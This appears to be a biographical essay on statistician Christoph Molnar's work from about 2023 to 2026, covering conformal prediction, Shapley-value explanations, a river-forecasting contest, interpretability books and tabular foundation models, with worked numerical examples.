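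For numerical predictions, such as rents, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error is 120 euros, each new flat gets an interval extending 120 euros either side of its predicted rent. In the university lecture *Conformal Prediction*, Mhalla (2025) explains why the errors can't come from the training data. The model has already adapted to those cases, so its errors on them tend to be too small and the intervals too narrow.

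The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. It fails if the company starts buying beans from another region, or if rents rise after the calibration data were collected. Molnar warns that the guarantee then "goes down the drain".

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over many cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and their sets contain the truth 97.5% of the time, while the sets for the hard cases contain it only 60% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but the 90% rate doesn't apply to someone whose case is hard. A doctor therefore can't tell a patient that their particular set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis.

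The bean company has the same problem, since the guarantee may fail for one variety and be exceeded for another. Molnar says the company needs a separate guarantee for each variety, and the book covers methods that provide one. But even these guarantees would not ensure pure bags. They would mean that 95% of Seker beans have "Seker" in their sets, whereas a customer wants to know how many beans in a Seker bag are Seker. If only 10 beans in 1,000 were Seker, an error rate of 5% among the other 990 could put about 50 wrong beans into the bag.

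### Dividing a prediction among features

Molnar describes his relationship with SHAP as a mix of "admiration and frustration". When he submitted papers on partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance during his doctorate, reviewers told him more than once to work on SHAP or LIME instead. He thought this was bad advice, but he also found SHAP useful.

The underlying rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how a group of players should divide what they earn together when they have contributed different amounts. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied his answer to the predictions of any model in 2010, but their work drew little response. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named the approach SHAP, and Molnar credits much of its success to their free software.

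SHAP treats the features as players and divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among them. For example, a model with two features, A and B, might predict 100 on average when neither value is known, 120 when only A is known, 110 when only B is known and 150 when both are. The difference to divide is 50. The amount each feature adds depends on which value becomes known first, so we average its contribution over both orders.

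| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 120 − 100 = 20 | 150 − 120 = 30 |
| B, then A | 150 − 110 = 40 | 110 − 100 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

Alone, A adds 20 and B adds 10. Together they add another 20 through their interaction, and the rule gives each of them half of it. For p features the formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

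where S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known, minus the overall average. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, it is always 1/2.

Shapley showed that only this rule meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total, players who always contribute the same must get the same share, a player who never contributes must get nothing, and a player's share in two combined games must equal the sum of their shares in each. These requirements are reasonable, but they define one particular idea of fairness, and Molnar notes that researchers do not agree on what such a division should look like.

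The results are also easy to misread. In the example, A has a value of 30, but removing A from the full prediction lowers it by 40, from 150 to 110. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation instead. Computing time is another problem, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features. The software usually has to estimate the values, although there is a fast method for models built from decision trees.

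SHAP also has the extrapolation problem discussed throughout Molnar's thesis. To treat a feature as unknown, the standard version fills in values from other cases, whether or not they fit the known values. Molnar suggests removing correlated features, explaining them as a group, or drawing only values that fit. But with the last option, a feature the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

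Molnar also argues more strongly against Cynthia Rudin's call for interpretable models in the book than he did in his thesis. He says that nobody can define exactly which models are interpretable, since even a linear regression is not interpretable when it has thousands of features, and that the most accurate models usually aren't interpretable. Yet his main example of finding a fault through interpretation supports Rudin. A model had learned that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia, because asthma patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment. Researchers noticed the fault because the model consisted of rules they could read.

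### More than one method, and a modest word

Molnar told DataTalks.Club that nobody should rely on a single interpretation method, but that if forced to choose, he would pick SHAP for its versatility. SHAP explains single predictions, and an analyst can combine many of these explanations to describe the whole model. In the newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he writes that permutation feature importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP usually gave him a coherent picture when he used them together, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in their standard forms all three extrapolate and can go wrong in the same way. A conditional method, or a model retrained without the feature, would be a better check.

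He is equally cautious in his choice of words. He changed the title of his first book to *Explainable AI*, then changed it back. He says that explaining something requires deep understanding, whereas you can interpret something you understand only in part. Some researchers call a model interpretable if people can read it directly and reserve "explainable" for methods applied to black boxes, but he finds the boundary too unclear to be useful. He isn't strict about his own distinction either, and often speaks of "explaining" a single prediction and "interpreting" a whole model. He advises anyone looking for a method to search for both terms.

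## Competition, science, tabular models and the search for a job (2023–2026)

### Forecasting rivers

Molnar wanted to stay in touch with practice while writing practical books, so he entered the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo, a machine learning contest that the company DrivenData held in several stages. The subject suited his interest in earth science, and the prizes were attractive. In his 2026 post about changing course, Molnar recalls spending three months on a competition, apparently this one, to prove to himself that he was "still in the data science game and not just an impostor".

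Participants had to forecast how much water would flow past 26 sites in the western United States over a season. Water managers use such forecasts for flood control and hydropower, and they need to know how uncertain the forecasts are, as Moshontz and Qi explain in *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages*. Each forecast therefore consisted of three quantiles. The actual flow should stay below the 10% quantile one time in ten, below the 50% quantile half the time and below the 90% quantile nine times in ten.

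The organisers compared a forecast q of the quantile τ with the actual flow y by means of the quantile loss, which is

2τ(y − q) if y is above q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

Suppose the 90% forecast is 500 thousand acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). If the flow is 520, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36. If it is 480, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. A forecast that is too low gets nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the best choice is a value that the flow stays below nine times out of ten.

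Molnar used gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects errors of the earlier ones. He trained ten such models for each quantile with the software xgboost and combined them. Their only inputs were the site, the date of the forecast, snow conditions and the river's earlier flow, and training took six seconds. He then adjusted the lower and upper forecasts so that the range between them would contain the actual flow 80% of the time. Conformal prediction is one way to do this. The forecaster measures how far each calibration case fell outside its range (a negative number if it fell inside), finds the value that about 80% of cases do not exceed, and moves both ends of the range outward by that amount.

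The contest drew 540 participants from 79 countries. Molnar came fourth overall, winning $30,000, and won another $25,000 for first place in the separate track for explaining forecasts. A panel considered rigour, efficiency and the clarity of the reports as well as accuracy, so Molnar's model was not necessarily the fourth most accurate. Rasyid Ridha, who had the best accuracy score of the five winners, used several more sources of data. He attributed an improvement of about 5 thousand acre-feet to these sources and better snow estimates. Most winners had an average loss between 85 and 90, so Molnar's short list of features may have made his forecasts somewhat less accurate.

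### Explaining the width of a forecast

Most uses of SHAP explain why a prediction is high or low. Molnar also wanted to explain why a forecast was uncertain, so he treated the gap between the 90% and 10% forecasts as the model's prediction. Model-agnostic methods work on both the gap and the forecasts.

In the following invented example, all numbers are in thousand acre-feet.

| | 90% forecast | 10% forecast | Gap |
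|---|---|---|---|
| Average over past cases | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Contribution of snow | +40 | +25 | +15 |
| Contribution of earlier flow | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| This forecast | 530 | 305 | 225 |

Snow raises both forecasts, but it raises the upper one by 15 more, so it widens the range by 15. Earlier flow lowers both forecasts and also widens the range, because it reduces the lower forecast more than the upper one. Subtracting one column from the other is valid because Shapley values add up across combined games, so the Shapley values for the difference between two predictions equal the differences between their Shapley values.

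The judges particularly liked his charts, which also explained how a forecast differed from the historical average and how it had changed since the previous one. If there is far more snow than usual but no more than at the last forecast, the snow explains why the forecast differs from the average but not why it changed. In April 2025, Molnar wrote again about how explanations depend on the comparison, in a newsletter post on SHAP subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA". A player's height stands out against the general population but hardly at all against other professional basketball players.

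His charts explain the model's uncertainty, which may differ from the real uncertainty about the river. The prize is also limited evidence that the charts help, since technical experts judged sample reports and nobody measured whether water managers made better decisions with them.

### What prediction leaves out

In late 2024 Molnar published *Supervised Machine Learning for Science* with Timo Freiesleben, who combines philosophy with machine learning. The two had worked together on papers about interpretability during their doctorates. Molnar pitched the idea for the book to Freiesleben at an office party two years before it was published.

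At the end of his thesis, Molnar had warned that interpretation methods were not ready to deliver facts about the world. Scientists were using machine learning anyway. In *Supervised Machine Learning for Science is published*, Molnar asks whether a researcher can train a model, print out the permutation feature importance "and call it science". He and Freiesleben thought that machine learning could be a tool for science but that nobody had justified its use well enough.

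They argue that a model can score well in a contest, with a small average error, and still leave a scientist not knowing how certain a prediction is, what would happen if someone intervened, or why the phenomenon occurs. The book therefore treats interpretability as one requirement among several, with chapters on uncertainty, causality, domain knowledge, robustness, generalising beyond the data, and reproducing and reporting results. Molnar considers Freiesleben's chapters on causality and robustness among the best overviews he has seen. The causality chapter distinguishes estimating the effect of a known cause from finding out which variables cause which, and also covers learning causal concepts from images.

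The chapter on domain knowledge explains how researchers can build what they know into a model, for example by designing a loss function that penalises the errors that matter in their field. They can also test a belief by checking whether adding it to the model improves predictions. The river contest provides an example. Many participants tried indices of large-scale climate patterns, but none of the winners kept them in a final model. That is a reason to doubt that the indices help with these forecasts, but it does not refute the climate science behind them. The patterns may affect rivers mainly through snow and rain, which the models already had as inputs.

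Like his first book, this one is free to read online and is also sold in paid editions. The authors felt that science should be open and that a book about it should be too.

### The third edition

By then *Interpretable Machine Learning* was seven years old. On 21 January 2025, Molnar published a newsletter post titled "Why I almost stopped working on Interpretable Machine Learning". On 13 March, Molnar (2025) published *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)*.

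Molnar calls it both a small and a big update. It has only two new chapters on methods. One covers ceteris paribus plots, also known as what-if plots, which show how the prediction for a single case changes as one feature changes. The other covers leave-one-feature-out (LOFO) importance, which is the rise in error when someone removes a feature and trains the model again:

LOFOⱼ = error of the model trained without feature j − error of the full model.

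Two further chapters introduce the goals of interpretability and give an overview of the methods. Molnar shortened the opening, moved the short stories to the back and added boxes with tips and warnings. The examples now cover correlations between features, which had caused a lot of trouble in his thesis. He also replaced bookdown with Quarto, a newer publishing system, and cleaned up the repository to make the book easier to maintain.

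One change corrected an embarrassing mistake. Molnar had coded the outcome in a cancer data set the wrong way round, which reversed every interpretation based on it. He replaced the data with measurements of penguins, which he considered more accessible and less sensitive. The methods had described the models correctly, so a reader could have caught the error only by knowing enough about cancer to see that a curve ran in the wrong direction. The mistake is a good argument for the book's new warnings and for the emphasis on domain knowledge in his book with Freiesleben.

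Molnar also wrote about large language models in his newsletter. On 8 April 2025 he published "Who's Really Making the Decisions?", subtitled "LLMs, tariffs, and the silent takeover of decisions". His next long series was about a related technology made for tables.

### Prediction without training

Boosted trees had been the usual choice for tabular data for years, and neural networks had repeatedly failed to displace them. In *The rise of tabular foundation models*, Molnar describes a new alternative: large neural networks pretrained on very many tables, mostly simulated ones. These models can make predictions on a new table without retraining. The best-known early examples are TabPFN and TabICL.

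To his surprise, the developers relied mainly on synthetic data. OpenML, a large public collection, has about 24,000 data sets, but pretraining uses millions. In simplified form, each round works as follows.

1. Choose the size of the table and the number of features at random.
2. Draw a random causal graph, in which arrows connect causes to effects and never form a loop, and choose a formula for each connection. Some effects follow a straight line and others jump.
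3. Generate rows from the graph. Keep some of the variables as features and another as the outcome.
4. Hide the outcome in some of the rows, let the network predict it, and adjust the network to reduce its errors.

The network is never given the graph. Because the third step drops some variables, the tables may lack an important cause, as real tables often do. The outcome can even cause one of the features.

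Suppose half of all simulated tables follow the rule y = 2x and half follow y = −2x. If the network gets no examples, its best prediction for x = 3 is the average of 6 and −6, which is 0. If it also gets one row with x = 1 and y = 2, the first rule must apply and it should predict 6. The network's weights stay the same for both predictions. It learned how to use examples during pretraining, and now it receives them together with the question. Specialists call this in-context learning.

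A Bayesian would describe the mix of simulated tables as the prior, meaning what the model expects before it sees any real data. The prediction approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where D is the table of examples and θ stands for one possible rule behind it. The integral averages the predictions of all the rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. Molnar notes that a network pretrained on sine waves would learn to predict sine waves, so a great deal depends on whether the simulated tables resemble real ones.

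For a bank, this means supplying data on its past customers, including their repayment records, along with data on the new applicants. The network represents each cell of the table as a list of numbers and updates that list several times using other cells in the same row and column. The bank does not have to train anything or tune settings, but it must supply the past customers' data again with every request. Molnar told Clark and Mangalik, in the podcast episode *Beyond Boosted Trees*, that this suits a company that scores all its customers overnight but is expensive for one that needs a single prediction at a time. The models are a few hundred megabytes, small enough for a laptop.

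### From "One More Algo" to conviction

At first, Molnar left open how important these models would become. They might become the standard way to make predictions from tables, a scenario he called "Revolution", or join the existing methods, which he called "One More Algo". He expected them to survive even in the second scenario, because they predict well and are easy to use. They also tend to make different errors from other models, so combining them with boosted trees can give better predictions than either alone. On the podcast, he compared them to random forests, which he usually tries first on a new problem to see how predictable it is.

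In *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, Molnar wrote that these models became serious competitors in early 2025 with the second version of TabPFN. On TabArena, a public comparison of prediction methods, the best of them had overtaken boosted trees, and only a computationally demanding combination of many models did better. Molnar pointed out that researchers from the laboratory behind TabPFN help run TabArena. He did not suspect them of wrongdoing but would have preferred an independent test.

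Molnar also feared that a field with a strong tradition of open software might become more closed. Several start-ups had formed to pretrain such models, whereas he had never heard of one devoted to random forests. Prior Labs, the German company behind TabPFN, let people use its newer weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) for research but charged for commercial use. He recommended TabICL v2, which is fully open source, but said he had tried only a few models, and only on toy data.

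By 9 June, when he put up the page for his next book, *Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), he was "convinced that foundation models change tabular machine learning". Benchmarks and his own small trials support the claim that these models predict well. Whether companies will reorganise their work around them also depends on cost, and his measurements of cost were less encouraging.

### The price of an explanation

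Molnar had devoted a doctorate and two books to model-agnostic methods, partly because he expected them to outlast any particular kind of model. Tabular foundation models tested that expectation, and in *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* he reports that the methods work without modification. He jokes that permutation feature importance (PFI) would work even if the predictions came from Bob in marketing filling in a spreadsheet on gut feeling.

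Unlike ordinary models, however, they are quick to train and slow to make predictions. Molnar calculated PFI for TabICL on a table with 1,000 rows, using 700 as examples and 300 for testing. With five features, each shuffled five times, the model had to predict the test rows 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 times. This took 104 seconds on his laptop, far longer than a random forest would need.

According to research that Molnar cites, the computation per test row grows roughly with m²/t, where m is the number of example rows and t is the number of test rows in one request. With 700 example rows, going from 300 test rows to 600 would halve the computation for each test row. An analyst can therefore avoid some of the computation by putting the original and the shuffled rows into the same request.

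The reversal also makes LOFO importance (which Molnar's newsletter calls LOCO, with "covariate" in place of "feature") more attractive. For a random forest, LOFO took about ten times as long as PFI because it required growing a new forest without the feature. For TabICL, the two took about the same time, because "retraining" only means sending the table without that column. The forest was still much faster overall, so LOFO's running time has improved only relative to PFI's.

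The two measures capture different things when features are correlated. If one feature duplicates another, its LOFO importance is close to zero, as is its conditional PFI, even if its ordinary PFI is high. Molnar returns to the distinction from his doctorate and calls PFI true to the model and LOFO true to the data. More cynically, he calls the difference "yet another case of correlation ruining interpretability". LOFO does not involve creating unrealistic rows, and a way to calculate it with little computation is useful to analysts who want to check a result from PFI.

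One worry raised on Clark and Mangalik's podcast was that companies would give up the near-perfect explainability of trees for a black box. Molnar replied that boosted trees are arguably black boxes too, and that people have learned to use many tools on them. He conceded that trees have a fast method for calculating SHAP values and that foundation models had no equivalent. TabICL has since gained a fast approximation. Because the model can handle missing values, the method can leave a cell blank instead of filling it with values from other cases. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) built the calculation into the network, so that it produces a prediction and its Shapley values together.

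Measuring uncertainty is easier with TabPFN and TabICL because they can already give any quantile of a numerical outcome, and conformal prediction still works. For the river contest, Molnar had trained a separate set of models for each of the three quantiles. He also told the podcast that he would update the book on science, because pretraining gives researchers a new way to use what they know. They could simulate data from the theory of their field and train an existing model further on it.

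### The field in the second half of 2026

New models have kept appearing since Molnar's overview. Google entered the field on 30 June 2026, when *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) presented a model for both classification and numerical prediction. By late July, every single model ranked above the best tuned boosted trees on the main community benchmark was a tabular foundation model, according to Machine Learning Times' *Tabular LLMs* (2026). Its author also tested the strongest model with unrestricted open weights on his own hardware and found that it beat tuned xgboost. This partly provides the independent check that Molnar had wanted.

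Ease of use is more doubtful. Kafritsas (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Not Plug-and-Play*, agrees that nobody has to train these models but warns that hidden default settings can determine whether the predictions are good or mediocre. Even passing the same table in a different format can change how the model treats it. Molnar had similarly noticed that TabPFN's predictions could depend on the order of the columns.

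### Looking for a team

In June 2026 Molnar still described himself on his home page as an author, educator and consultant, and called tabular foundation models his "latest obsession". In his post "Time for a change", online by 23 July, he wrote that he had made a living from his books, but that saying no to everything except writing had made his world feel smaller. Workshops, consulting and the competition had helped for a while.

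He missed working with colleagues towards a shared goal, the chance events that come with being part of something larger, and even deadlines. He had no job lined up but had started applying for machine learning and data science positions and was having first conversations. He asked readers to write to him if they knew of an opening.

Molnar planned to continue the newsletter, perhaps less regularly, and thought some employers might want him to write it as part of the job. He had published a few chapters of *Tabular Foundation Models* online and intended to keep writing the book during his job search, though it would probably be shorter than planned and cover only the essentials.
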